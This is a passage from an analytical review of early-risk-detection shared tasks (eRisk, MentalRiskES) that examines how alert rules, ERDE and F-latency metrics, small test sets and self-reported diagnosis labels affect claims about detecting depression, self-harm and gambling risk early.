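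In the 2025 gambling task, each of the four scores had a different winner. The systems could hardly tell the two groups apart; the highest accuracy was 58%. UNSL's run 2 came first in the official ranking, but its ERDE5 (lower is better) was 0.639, well above the 0.519 for never alerting. VerbaNexAI-Lab's run 0 had the best ERDE5 but ranked 27th, and its figures match those of a system that alerts on everyone. It also beat UNSL's run 2 on ERDE30 (0.250 vs. 0.389) and F-latency (0.677 vs. 0.506).

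The share of at-risk users explains the F-latency result. In this test set, 83 of 160 users are at risk, so alerting on all 160 gives an F1 of 0.68. Alerting on everyone gave an F1 of about 0.20 in the 2025 eRisk test and 0.13 in the 2021 gambling test. F-latency therefore penalises this behaviour much more heavily when a smaller share of users is at risk.

### Good alerts with a useless ranking

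A good F1 does not guarantee that a system's risk numbers rank users well.

UET-Psyche-Warriors' run 2 in the 2025 test had an F1 of 0.73 and a speed of 0.94. After one thread, nine of its ten top-ranked users were depressed. After 100 threads only one was, and after 500 none were. Its NDCG@100 after 500 threads was 0.12, close to the score of about 0.11 that a random order would get, because 11% of the users were depressed.

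In 2026, some systems again had good F1 scores but poor rankings. UET-PsyWar and Lotu-ixa had F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76, but both ended with an NDCG@100 of 0.23, where a random order would score a little under 0.2. Lotu-ixa's ranking had still scored 0.59 after 100 threads. DeepCare had the best ranking but the lowest F1 in the table because, despite a precision of 0.95, it alerted on only about 57% of the depressed users. Its risk scores evidently contained more information than its cautious alerts used.

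Perhaps some programs stop updating a user's risk number once they have alerted on that user, since the alert is final. The people most clearly at risk would then fall in the ranking as others' numbers kept changing. In that case, the collapse in the ranking scores might do little harm in a service that had already acted on the alerts, but it would be a serious fault if the classifier had lost track of who was depressed as it read more posts. The ranking scores can't distinguish these two explanations, and F1, ERDE and speed don't show the collapse at all.

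A team can also score zero because it stopped early. FU-TU-DFKI's ranking scores are all 0.00 after 500 and 1,000 threads because the team had stopped at thread 449. Between threads 1 and 100, however, its top ten went from nine depressed users to none, which was a real decline in its ranking.

### How much a narrow win is worth

The official tables cover hundreds or thousands of users, but most of the information about misses and delays comes from the 64 to 164 at-risk users in each test. The tables give no confidence intervals.

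In the 2021 self-harm test, UNSL's run 0 beat its run 4 on ERDE50, scoring 0.034 against 0.038 (lower is better). The gap equals the penalty for missing about six people. Assuming run 0 found everyone run 4 found plus 23 others, chance would shift the gap by up to about nine missed people in either direction in 95% of new groups of 152 drawn from the same population. A different group could therefore easily have put run 4 ahead. The range would be wider if the two runs found partly different people.

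Larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. HIT-SCIR's run 4 found 16 more people than Lotu-Ixa's run 3, and the same kind of calculation gives a margin of error of about seven. No plausible sampling error could reverse the difference between 109 and 1,010 false alarms in the gambling test. The disagreements between ERDE5 and F1 are therefore reliable. First place among the leading teams of 2026 is uncertain, because with so few depressed users, a difference of 0.01 in F1 amounts to about one person.

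Most teams submit several runs, often with small variations, so the winner is the best of many attempts, and some of its lead will be luck. HIT-SCIR's five runs had F1 scores from 0.82 to 0.85, and I wouldn't conclude much from their order.

Chiu is unusual in giving intervals. In tests on the 2025 users, divided into five parts, a version with a fixed threshold had an average ERDE50 of 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.059. The equivalent run scored 0.08 in the official 2026 test, outside the interval. Its recall fell from 20 out of 20 on one group of 2025 users to 0.71 on the new ones. Chiu attributes the worse ERDE50 to the larger test set and to differences between the two years' data. A larger test set would not raise an average by itself, so the change in the data is the better explanation. An interval calculated from one year's users covers chance variation within that collection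 but not the differences between those users and new ones, even on the same site and for the same condition.

Scores were much lower for the gambling users on Telegram and Twitch than in eRisk, where every result comes from Reddit. But the platform wasn't the only difference. At-risk Reddit users in the 2021 tests had written more than 330 posts and comments each on average, at 26 to 31 words apiece, while the gambling users averaged about 60 posts of seven words. The gambling users also wrote in another language, and even the low-risk group gambled to some extent. With so many differences, the results can't show how much of the drop was due to the platform.

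## Experiments with rules for when to alert

A screening system's results depend on both its alert rule and its *reader*, the part (usually a classifier) that estimates a person's risk from their posts. Every team uses its own reader and its own rule, so the official results mix the effects of the two. A few teams have varied one while keeping the other fixed, which makes it possible to estimate what each contributes.

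### How the same estimates lead to different alerts

Suppose a reader's estimates for one user over seven rounds are 0.40, 0.62, 0.45, 0.58, 0.73, 0.78 and 0.81, and stay high after that.

| Alert rule | Round of alert | ERDE5 cost if the user is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 2 | 0.047 |
| Falling threshold: 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, then 0.70 | 5 | 0.500 |
| Three estimates in a row above 0.5 | 6 | 0.731 |
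| Threshold of 0.7, but only after more than ten posts | 11 | 0.998 |

All four alerts receive almost no penalty under ERDE50. The stricter rules only delay the alert for this user. They help with users whose estimate jumps once, perhaps after a single sad post, and then falls back.

Saad, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Early Detection of Depression*, applied the falling thresholds in the table to each user's average score. They required strong evidence for an alert based on one or two posts and accepted weaker evidence when there were more posts. ERDE's formula implies the opposite, that the required certainty should rise as the deadline approaches. But that implication depends on treating every estimate as accurate, and an estimate based on one post deserves less trust.

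A falling threshold can also worsen the ERDE score if it falls too late. The stepped threshold that Chiu tested reached its lowest level only after round 50, just past the ERDE50 deadline. On 179 validation users, its ERDE50 was 0.053, worse than the 0.027 for a fixed threshold. The published counts imply that about six of its 18 correct alerts came too late to reduce the error much.

*Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media* introduced the *risk window*, a rule that waits for several positive predictions in a row before alerting. *Early Depression Detection in Social Media* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one type of reader with and without the window on the 2017 test users, running each version five times from different random starting points. With the window, the average F1 rose from 0.549 to 0.588 and ERDE50 improved from 0.104 to 0.099, but ERDE5 worsened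 from 0.127 to 0.136. In an earlier test in *ESDM* (Wang, Zi and colleagues, 2024), F1 rose by a similar amount, but neither ERDE score improved.

Averaging is another way to ignore brief jumps in risk. Larrayoz, Casillas and Pérez (2025), in *Leveraging Conversational Context and Semantic Relabeling for Early Depression Detection*, averaged the risk of all threads so far and alerted when the average passed a threshold. This rule reacts slowly to a real change. If somebody's first 100 threads score 0.1 and the next ten score 0.9, the average is still only 0.17. The Lotu-Ixa runs that led on ERDE5 in 2025, with a precision of at most 0.53, used this rule. Larrayoz and colleagues attribute the low precision to a threshold that was too low, which they had to choose on training data that lacked the surrounding conversations.

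### Five rules on one reader

The cleanest comparison of alert rules comes from the 2025 depression test. *HIT-SCIR@eRisk2025* (Zi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes five runs that combined the votes of the same three models and differed only in the alert rule.

| Threshold | Positives in a row | Precision | Recall | Median delay, in threads | ERDE5 | ERDE50 | F-latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
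| 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.82 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changed very little, probably because few estimates fell in that range. *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression* (2022), whose design Zi and colleagues built on, also reports very little change in its own system when the threshold varied from 0.3 to 0.8. Tuning improved weaker readers more, but they still performed worse than the stronger ones.

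Waiting for three positives in a row had a clearer effect. Compared with the single reading at 0.7, it found the same 96 depressed users and raised about five fewer false alarms among 807 controls. The typical alert came four threads later, or about 17 days at those users' average pace. The two rules have equal ERDE50 and F-latency scores, but the slower one scores 50% worse on ERDE5. Whether five fewer false alarms justify a 17-day delay depends on what a false alarm leads to, which none of these scores measure.

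A stricter alert rule cannot make up for a model that classifies users poorly. Saad and colleagues ran one model under two rules in the same test. The simple rule alerted as soon as the probability passed 0.5, and its results match those of a system that alerts on everybody. The stricter rule waited for at least five writings and required the last five predictions to average more than 0.7. It raised about 590 false alarms, roughly 200 fewer than the simple rule, but missed six depressed users. Its ERDE5 was worse, at 0.15 against 0.11 for the simple rule, because most of its correct alerts came after the fifth thread.

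### The three UNSL policies

Loyola, Burdisso and colleagues (2021), in *UNSL at eRisk 2021*, entered three kinds of alert rule in that year's gambling and self-harm tasks.

The first kind of rule raises an alert when a classifier's probability passes a threshold and the user has written more than *n* posts. The team tried many combinations on its own validation data and kept those with the best F-latency. Three of the four runs of this kind used an *n* of 10 and had a median delay of 11, while the other used an *n* of 3 and had a median delay of 4. At least half of the correct alerts in each run therefore came as soon as the post minimum allowed.

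This minimum suits F-latency, which deducts only 4% of F1 for a median delay of 11. A slightly more accurate system easily offsets that loss. Under ERDE5, the same delay makes every correct alert almost worthless, so the gambling run with the best F1 scored worse than never alerting. If the team had tuned to ERDE5, it would presumably have chosen a much smaller *n* and accepted more false alarms.

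The second kind, EARLIEST, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One network summarises the posts so far, a second classifies the user, and a third decides whether to stop reading. The third network receives a reward when the classification is right and a penalty for reading longer. Loyola and colleagues added the condition that the system alerts only if it classifies the user as "at risk".

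All four EARLIEST runs alerted on most users. One gambling run flagged 158 of the 164 gamblers, but also about 1,720 of the 2,184 controls. Its ERDE5 of 0.066 was still better than the 0.073 of the team's best run, which had 109 false alarms. The reader's estimates were informative, since nine of its ten top-ranked users after one post were gamblers, but most of that information was lost when the estimates were turned into alerts.

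For the third kind, a simple classifier called SS3 adds up values for all the words a person has written, and the rule compares the total with everyone else's. It alerts when

score > median + γ × MAD,

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a user's score and the median. If the median is 2, the MAD is 3 and γ is 2, the threshold is 8. It moves as people write more, so whether a person gets an alert depends partly on who else is in the group.

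Two self-harm runs used the same SS3 reader with different values of γ. Raising γ from 2 to 2.5 removed 39 of 141 false alarms and lost six of 122 correct alerts. F1 rose from 0.588 to 0.627, but ERDE5, ERDE50 and the median delay did not change. On the previous year's validation data, γ = 2 had given the better balance, so the best setting changed within a year even though the site and condition were the same.

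### Snugi-AI-v2, a learned rule

Chiu's 2026 system replaces the hand-made rule with the small neural network described earlier. Its five inputs summarise the reader's probabilities, the round number and the amount of text. The system alerts only after three high outputs in a row.

For each depressed user, the network was trained to output "alert" in the first round in which the reader's probability passed 0.5, and "wait" in every other round. For controls, the target was always "wait". Chiu describes the network as trained to minimise ERDE50 directly, but ERDE50 was used only to decide when to stop training. The system alerts only after three high values in a row. A network that matched its targets perfectly would never produce three in a row, so the system works because the network learned the targets only approximately.

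Chiu compared the two rules by cross-validation on the five parts of the 2025 data. The learned rule's average ERDE50 was 0.029, 21% below the fixed threshold's 0.037. Over all 909 users, the difference equals the penalty for missing about seven people. The learned rule's 95% interval, 0.012 to 0.046, overlaps widely with the fixed threshold's, but Chiu reports that the learned rule did better in all five parts, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

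The gain almost disappears on the separate validation set of 179 users, 20 of them depressed. The learned rule scored 0.0267 with 16 false alarms and three misses, and the fixed threshold scored 0.0274 with 17 false alarms and no misses. Multiplying each score by 179 and subtracting the penalty for false alarms leaves three units for each rule. The learned rule's units come from its three misses, while the fixed threshold's must come from three correct alerts made well after round 50. The learned rule therefore scored better on ERDE50 only because it raised one fewer false alarm, even though the fixed threshold eventually found three more depressed users.

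That reading relies on Chiu's results table, but according to Chiu's text, all five runs missed the same three depressed users, which can't be true if the fixed threshold had a recall of 1. ERDE50 would be the same either way.

The false-alarm cost is also uncertain. Chiu gives it as 0.1296, carried over from the 2017 test, although 11.2% of the 2025 users were depressed. With a cost of 0.1296, the learned rule's misses and false alarms alone would add up to 0.0283, more than its published score of 0.0267. The validation scores fit a cost of 20/179, or 0.112, which is the share of depressed users in the validation set. The learned rule stays narrowly ahead with either cost.

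Waiting for three high values seems to have helped little. On the validation set, ERDE50 was 0.0274 when one high value was enough, 0.0280 with two and 0.0267 with three, with 17, 18 and 16 false alarms respectively. Chiu credits the third confirmation with an improvement of 0.0023, but that figure is the difference between a cross-validation average and a score from the single validation set.

The official 2026 test used 523 new users.

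| Run | Reader | Alert rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median delay | F-latency | ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard | Fixed threshold | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 1 | Standard | Stepped threshold | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 14 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Standard | Learned | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Standard, plus other people's posts | Learned | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
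| 4 | Larger model | Learned | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

ERDE50 rose from about 0.027 on the validation set to between 0.07 and 0.09 on the official test. Part of the increase comes from the test's larger share of depressed users, which raises ERDE by itself. Dividing ERDE50 by each set's share of depressed users gives 0.24 for the learned rule on the validation set and between 0.35 and 0.56 on the official test, so the system also got worse.

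Runs 0 and 2 use the same reader and both require three high values before an alert, so comparing them shows the effect of the learned rule. The learned rule improved ERDE50 from 0.08 to 0.07 and brought the typical alert forward by one thread. It also found perhaps three to five fewer depressed people, with no gain in precision. The fixed threshold made fewer heavily penalised mistakes, so its worse ERDE50 must come from correct alerts after the deadline. A service that considers help worthless after 50 threads, or about seven months, should prefer the learned rule. Most services would probably rather find the extra people, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

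Chiu also tried to train the rule by reinforcement learning, but the rule ended up alerting on everyone. Chiu attributes this to having too few users and too little feedback. If the reward was based on ERDE50, the metric may have contributed, because alerting on everyone scores about the same as alerting on no one, so training would do little to move the rule away from either. Wang and colleagues, who got an F1 of only 0.27 from EARLIEST on the 2017 data, argue that reinforcement learning doesn't suit this task because it is useful when a program has many paths to explore, and here the only choice is where to stop in a single sequence of posts.

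### Empathetic writers and quiet users

Some mistakes recurred under every rule Chiu tried. The nine control users who wrote with empathy about depression got an alert in all five runs, and the reader gave each of them a probability above 0.97. These nine users account for more than half of the learned rule's 16 false alarms. Without them, its precision would have been 0.71 instead of 0.52. Waiting longer would not have helped, because the reader's estimates for them never fell.

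Also including other people's posts from each thread might reduce false alarms. Run 3 did this, and on the official test it raised about 40% fewer false alarms than run 2, with almost the same recall and the same median delay. Chiu suggests that the surrounding conversation helps distinguish someone giving support from someone who needs it. The validation set doesn't confirm this, since the two runs made the same number of mistakes there.

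The opposite problem is a depressed person who rarely writes about their depression. The three depressed users whom Chiu's reader never rated above 0.30 may be examples. The larger language model did no better on the one user for whom Chiu compares the two, with a maximum rating of 0.26 against 0.25. The rule's inputs may add to the problem. Depressed users in this data wrote about 2.6 times as much as controls, so a depressed person who writes little looks more like a control.

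Chiu also tried keeping only the posts that resembled items from Beck's Depression Inventory, the questionnaire that eRisk used for its severity task. ERDE50 doubled from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter kept the empathetic controls' most depressive-sounding posts and removed the low-key posts that were some users' only sign of depression. Zi and colleagues also select posts by their similarity to questionnaire items, and they had the best results of 2025. Their selection step is trained together with the classifier, which may explain the difference, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

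### Better reading and better timing

The table below compares changes to the alert rule with changes to the reader. The MIND rows come from Yu and colleagues, whose system alerts at the first positive prediction. Its reader uses a language model to pick out and interpret the most worrying posts. It also uses the time of day a person posts and an average of everything they have written. ESDM, Wang and colleagues' system, learns when to stop, with a penalty for each post it waits.

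| Change | F1 | ERDE5 | ERDE50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert rule** | | | |
| HIT-SCIR: three positives in a row instead of one | 0.82 → 0.85 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| SS3: γ from 2 to 2.5 | 0.588 → 0.627 | 0.064 → 0.064 | 0.038 → 0.038 |
| ESDM: penalty for delay added in training | 0.653 → 0.662 | 0.126 → 0.109 | 0.108 → 0.077 |
| **Reader** | | | |
| MIND: average of all posts added | 0.668 → 0.671 | 0.106 → 0.080 | 0.078 → 0.069 |
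| MIND: posting times added | 0.633 → 0.671 | 0.094 → 0.080 | 0.078 → 0.069 |
| MIND: language model instead of template matching | 0.655 → 0.671 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.093 → 0.069 |

The largest improvements in ERDE5 came from better classifiers, with the alert rule unchanged. Adding the average of all posts left F1 almost the same but cut ERDE5 by a quarter, about as much as moving ten of the 52 depressed users' alerts from after the fifth post to before it. A better classifier needs less text to identify the same users, so its alerts come sooner. A lower ERDE therefore doesn't prove that the rule is better, even when F1 stays the same.

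ESDM's delay penalty is the best evidence here that training a model to alert early can work. The improvement in ERDE50 is equivalent to moving about twelve people's alerts from after the 50th post to before it, with no loss of F1. But the penalty affects the whole model during training, so it may also have changed how the model reads posts. Wang and colleagues also report only the best of three training runs. When Yu and colleagues ran ESDM five times, limited to each user's latest 64 posts, its average F1 was 0.588 instead of 0.662, and its average ERDE50 was slightly worse than that of an older system with no learned rule for when to alert.

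### Does tuning to ERDE improve screening?

Tuning to a score tends to improve it. Trotzek and colleagues noted in 2018 that good ERDE scores need specially chosen thresholds. UNSL tuned to F-latency and won on it, and Chiu's learned runs had the best ERDE50 of the five. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* reports less consistent results for a model trained towards ERDE30. Giving the model the number of posts it had read improved F1 in all four comparisons with the same model without that number. On eating disorders, ERDE30 also improved, from 0.088 to 0.062 in the faster version. On depression, the faster version's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.81, but its ERDE30 worsened from 0.140 to 0.150.

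An earlier alert can improve ERDE without giving a service much to act on. Wang and colleagues describe a depressed user on whom ESDM alerted at the 37th post, in which the user wrote that it was "completely natural to want to make amends". Two other systems alerted at posts 100 and 103, in which the user wrote about not wanting to exist. Wang and colleagues see the earlier alert as catching depression before it became severe, and under ERDE50 it reduces the penalty from 1 to 0. A reviewer would have found little in post 37 to justify contacting anyone, although the earlier posts might have contained more.

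A fair test would save one model's risk estimates for every user and round, then apply several alert rules to them, including one tuned to ERDE50, one tuned to F-latency and a plain fixed threshold. Each rule would have to raise the same number of false alarms on new users. The test would then compare the share of at-risk people each rule had flagged after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 writings. If the ERDE-tuned rule were ahead at most of these points, it would be better at screening. If it led only around the 50th writing and fell behind later, tuning would have only fitted it to the ERDE50 deadline. A quick first check would be to score the same alerts using a deadline that none of the rules was tuned to, such as 20 or 100 writings.

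Clinicians could then read each person's posts up to the alert, without knowing the person's label or which rule raised the alert, and say whether they would make contact. An alert that comes 60 posts sooner is more useful if clinicians would have acted on it.

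## What the labels can and cannot say about being early

A clinician reviewing an alert would want to know whether the person was already ill, and for how long, but the eRisk data don't include this information. Each user has a single label, at risk or control, for the whole history, and the delay is counted from the first writing the organisers collected. ERDE and latency therefore measure how little text a system needs to recognise somebody who at some point states a diagnosis. That is a fair way to compare systems, but it doesn't show how early in the illness the alert came.

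### One label for years of posts

The label comes from one sentence in which the user reports a diagnosis. Parapar and colleagues give the example "Today, I was diagnosed with depression", which dates the diagnosis to the day. "I was diagnosed with depression" also counts, but it could refer to a diagnosis made last week or in childhood. With either sentence, the user counts as a positive case from the first writing to the last, a period that averaged 4.6 years in the 2025 test.

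Suppose a system alerts on four such users at their third writing.

| When the user was depressed | What the alert achieves | ERDE5 cost |
|---|---|---|
| From two years before the first writing until now | Comes two years after the illness began | 0.119 |
| Only in a period that ended before the first writing | Finds a past illness | 0.119 |
| From the week of the first writing | Comes early in the illness | 0.119 |
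| From three years after the first writing | Comes before the illness began | 0.119 |

ERDE gives all four alerts the same penalty, and the latency-based scores don't distinguish them either. The last alert might be a remarkable early warning or a lucky guess, and the label doesn't show which.

The wording rule can also put similar people in opposite groups. Someone who recovered years ago is a positive case if they write "I was diagnosed with depression in 2010", but could end up among the controls if they write "I used to be depressed", which doesn't meet the rule. This may have happened to the control users in Chiu's test who wrote about their own past depression.

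### How old the stated diagnoses are

In *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) tried to determine how long before a post the diagnosis it mentions had happened. They randomly selected 598 posts from a large Reddit collection built on self-reported depression diagnoses. At least two annotators read each diagnosis statement with 300 characters of text on either side, and a third settled disagreements.

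| Time from diagnosis to post | Statements |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 months | 27 |
| 2 months to 1 year | 37 |
| 1 to 3 years | 29 |
| More than 3 years | 97 |
| In the past, but too vague to place | 176 |
| No indication | 232 |

Only 190 of the 598 statements could be placed in a definite period, and about half of those diagnoses were more than three years old. The share may be lower in the whole collection, because people whose depression is over are more likely to say when they were diagnosed than people who are still ill. Still, in a 2025 history of average length, a diagnosis made three years before the statement would predate the first writing unless the statement came in the last 1.6 years of the history.

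The annotators also judged whether the person still had the condition. They marked 318 cases as current or probably current, 55 as past or probably past, and 225 as unknown. Two annotators chose the same point on the five-point scale only 52% of the time, so these numbers are rough. They agreed more often, 66% of the time, on how long ago the person was diagnosed.

Even a precise date would be the date of the diagnosis. MacAvaney and colleagues explicitly tell annotators not to record when the condition began, which may have been months or years earlier. An alert between onset and diagnosis would be usefully early, because it could bring treatment forward. An alert after the diagnosis would often concern someone a doctor already knows about, though that person may still need help.

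Programs did poorly at the same job. The best classifier for the age of the diagnosis had an average F1 of 0.46 across the categories, and the best for the state of the condition had 0.44. These were simple 2018 methods, and a current language model would probably do better. But 306 of the 598 statements contained no time expression, so no model could extract a date from them.

### How long a label stays true

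Depression often comes in episodes, so a label that was right when someone disclosed a diagnosis may be wrong a few years later. To find out how often, Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, collected tweets up to 2021 from Twitter users who had disclosed a depression diagnosis by 2015. For a sample of these users, a classifier picked up to 30 tweets per person from each period as the most indicative of depression, and an annotator read them for clinical signs.

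| Period | Disclosed a diagnosis: at least some evidence | Disclosed a diagnosis: strong evidence | Controls: strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 136 (63%) | 3 of 83 |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 28 (26%) | 2 of 50 |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 16 (20%) | 0 of 40 |

One doctoral student did the main coding, and agreement with two other annotators was only fair to moderate. Thirty tweets can miss a great deal, so the 39% doesn't mean that the other 61% had recovered. But the fall is large, and the annotator used the same procedure in every period. An average history in the 2025 eRisk test is long enough for many people's condition to change.

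Three of 83 controls is about 4%, but with so few people the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If 4% of the 807 controls in the 2025 eRisk test were depressed, that would be about 30 people, roughly as many as the false alarms from HIT-SCIR's best run. Some of the alerts that lowered its precision may therefore have been correct.

Harrigian and Dredze also trained classifiers on each period. The AUC fell only from 0.71 in the first period to 0.66 and 0.68 in the later ones, although a classifier should do much worse on the later tweets if half the labels had lapsed. The annotator may have missed signs that the classifier could use, or the classifier may have partly detected the sort of person who discloses a diagnosis in public. These users were unusually open about sex, family conflict and drugs, and often got into angry exchanges.

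The second explanation would be a problem for the timing scores. Openness and irritability can show in a person's first few posts, whether or not the person is ill at the time. A system that relied on these traits could alert almost immediately and get an excellent ERDE5 and a speed near 1 without detecting the onset of illness.

### Checks against clinical assessment

A stated diagnosis can also be wrong from the start. In *Validity of a self-reported diagnosis of depression* (2008), Sanchez-Villegas, Schlatter and colleagues asked university graduates in a long-running postal study whether a physician had ever diagnosed them with depression, then compared the answers with a structured clinical interview. The interview confirmed 46 of 62 self-reported diagnoses, or 74%, according to *Trajectories of change after a health-education program in Japan*. With a sample this small, the margin of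 error is about ten percentage points either way. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) calls the agreement between self-reported diagnoses and interviews modest, and recommends interviews or well-tested questionnaires instead.

Those graduates were answering a researcher's question, whereas statements on social media can also be jokes or quotations. In *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*, a psychiatrist and another clinician read the apparent disclosures of 671 Twitter users, with the ten tweets before and after each, and judged 146 genuine, 101 uncertain and 424 not genuine. eRisk's manual check should remove most false matches of this kind, so the proportion of genuine disclosures behind its labels is surely higher than 146 in 671. However, the check can't establish whether a sincere statement is true.

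The most direct test of what a classifier learns from such labels also concerns schizophrenia. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained four models on different kinds of label. They tested each model by cross-validation on its own kind of data, then on 20 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 9 healthy controls. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

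| How the training data identified people with schizophrenia | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on clinical patients |
|---|---|---|
| They followed a schizophrenia organisation's account | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| They stated a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| They stated a diagnosis that clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| They had a clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on stated diagnoses did poorly on real patients, scoring 0.38, while the model trained on patients did well, scoring 0.82. With only 29 test users, 0.38 can't be distinguished from guessing, but the gap between the two scores is hard to attribute to chance.

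The models differed in platform as well as in labels. The first three were trained on Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook, so only the patient-trained model was tested on the platform it had learned from. Ernala and colleagues argue that the two platforms were linguistically equivalent, citing word-similarity scores of 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the controls. That measure seems too coarse to settle the matter, because the stated-diagnosis data and the patient data also scored 0.98, and the model trained on the stated-diagnosis data still failed on the patient data.

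None of these studies compared the timing of alerts with a clinical record. They show that stated diagnoses are an imperfect guide to who is ill and an even weaker guide to when someone is ill.

### Posts as a clock

Even if the onset date were known exactly, counting posts would be a poor way to measure time. Eight threads take about a month at the average pace of the depressed users in the 2025 test, but somebody in acute crisis may write eight posts in an hour.

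Under the rules that eRisk used until 2025, with one writing per round, an alert at the eighth post had an ERDE5 score of 0.95, which is nearly the worst possible, and a speed of 0.97, which is nearly perfect. Both scores were the same whether the eight posts were written within an hour or over a month. Under the newer rules, eight posts in a single thread count as one round, so the delay would be 1.

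Releasing whole threads also makes it harder to tell how early an alert is. The server includes every reply, even those other people wrote after the user's own comment. A system may therefore base its alert on a reply that didn't exist when the user posted, and a live service would have had to wait for that reply.

Six weeks without a post add nothing to the delay, because there is no new round without a new post. Trotzek and colleagues note that depression can lead to social withdrawal, so a person who is getting worse may stop posting.

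The organisers could also report the delay in days, since the data includes the date of each post. This would distinguish a delay of an hour from a delay of a month. The starting point would still be arbitrary and unrelated to the person's health, because a heavy poster's delay is measured from the oldest writing that Reddit let the organisers retrieve.

### Dates that gave away the label

The dates caused a different problem in the 2017 data. Trotzek and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the time of each user's latest post, and it scored an F1 of 0.78 on the test set. UNSLA, the official run with the best ERDE50 that year, had an F1 of about 0.59.

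The leak came from how the organisers chose the two groups. They picked control users who had posted shortly before collection, while the depressed users' last posts were spread over a longer period. A recent last post therefore suggested that the user was a control.

A team could use this feature only after the tenth and last chunk arrived, so it threatened F1 more than the early-detection scores. There's no evidence that any team exploited it. Trotzek and colleagues left the timestamps out of their own models and sent an analysis to the organisers, who said they would fix the problem for 2018.

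Other differences between the groups are visible much sooner. In the 2017 test data, 26% of the control users' messages had a title and no text, typically a shared link, compared with 5% of the depressed users' messages. Trotzek and colleagues observe that many control messages were just headlines or single short sentences. A program can learn to tell people who discuss things from people who share links, and it needs only a few posts from each person to do so. That would produce early, correct alerts that have little to do with depression. It isn't clear how much the competing systems relied on this difference.

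The 2025 groups also differ in the time their histories cover, which averaged 1,695 days for depressed users and 958 for controls. If both groups' histories end at about the same time, the date of the first thread alone would help separate the groups in round 1. The organisers could check this by publishing the score of a classifier that uses only dates, as Trotzek and colleagues did for 2017.

### When the negative users are at risk too

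ERDE's assumption that negative users need no early help did not hold in the 2025 MentalRiskES gambling task. Everyone in the data gambled to some degree, and the organisers labelled each user as high or low risk from their complete posting history.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder*, by the UNSL team, argues that this changes what "early" means, because the system has to detect when an existing risk becomes serious instead of looking for its first signs. A label based on a user's whole history doesn't record when the risk became serious, or whether that happened during the history at all, since the user could have been at high risk from the first post.

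The two groups were hard to tell apart. Of the 1,000 most frequent words in each group's training posts, 735 were the same. UNSL's three models all alerted on the same 57 test users, and 22 of those had the low-risk label. Many of the 22 expressed strong emotions about wins and losses in sports betting or cryptocurrency trading, so a counsellor might well want to hear about some of them.

This change may explain some of the teams' poor ERDE scores, as the paper suggests, but UNSL's alert rule is a simpler explanation for its own winning run's score. The rule required ten high-risk predictions, so no alert could come before the tenth post, well past the ERDE5 deadline. The run's ERDE5 would have been bad with any definition of a negative user. Ordinary mistakes explain much of the rest of the poor scores, because every team's accuracy was low.

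One remedy UNSL proposes is a later deadline, such as 50 posts. But the test users averaged 59 posts, so a system could read three quarters of a typical history with almost no penalty, and the score would hardly measure earliness. UNSL's better proposal is to give each user a separate deadline based on their behaviour. That would fit the task, but someone would first have to identify when each person's risk became serious, and the labels don't include that information.

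The paper also objects that ERDE penalizes every false alarm equally, even though an alert on a low-risk user after two posts is a guess and one after fifty ambiguous posts might be reasonable caution. The objection seems right for a group in which everybody gambles, and it also applies to eRisk's controls if some of them are unwell.

### Why the organisers use stated diagnoses, and what they have improved

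Clinical labels would be better, but they are expensive and hard to share. Ernala and colleagues describe how hard it is to recruit vulnerable patients, protect their data and involve clinicians at every stage. Their study had 88 patients, compared with 412 people found through stated diagnoses. MacAvaney and colleagues say that surveys generally yield hundreds of users, while automated searches yield tens of thousands.

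Privacy is an even bigger obstacle for a shared task. Harrigian and Dredze point out that hospitals often can't release clinical data outside their own institution. In 2025, 128 teams registered for eRisk, and public posts with a stated diagnosis can be shared with all of them. The eRisk organisers also have limited assessor time, so they use software to select which users to check by hand.

Most researchers in the field have made similar compromises. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, reviewed 67 studies of depression detection published from 2022 to 2025. Clinical assessments or medical records supplied 7.4% of the labels and standard questionnaires 10.3%. Most of the rest came from people judging posts. Only four studies tried to predict how symptoms would develop.

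eRisk has added better labels in its other tasks. The severity tasks use questionnaires that volunteers filled in. In the 2024 version, on eating disorders, the organisers planned to collect each person's posts immediately afterwards, which ties the answers to a known date, although these tasks don't test when to alert. In a 2025 pilot, three clinicians agreed on the depression scores, but the twelve "people" they assessed were characters played by a language model.

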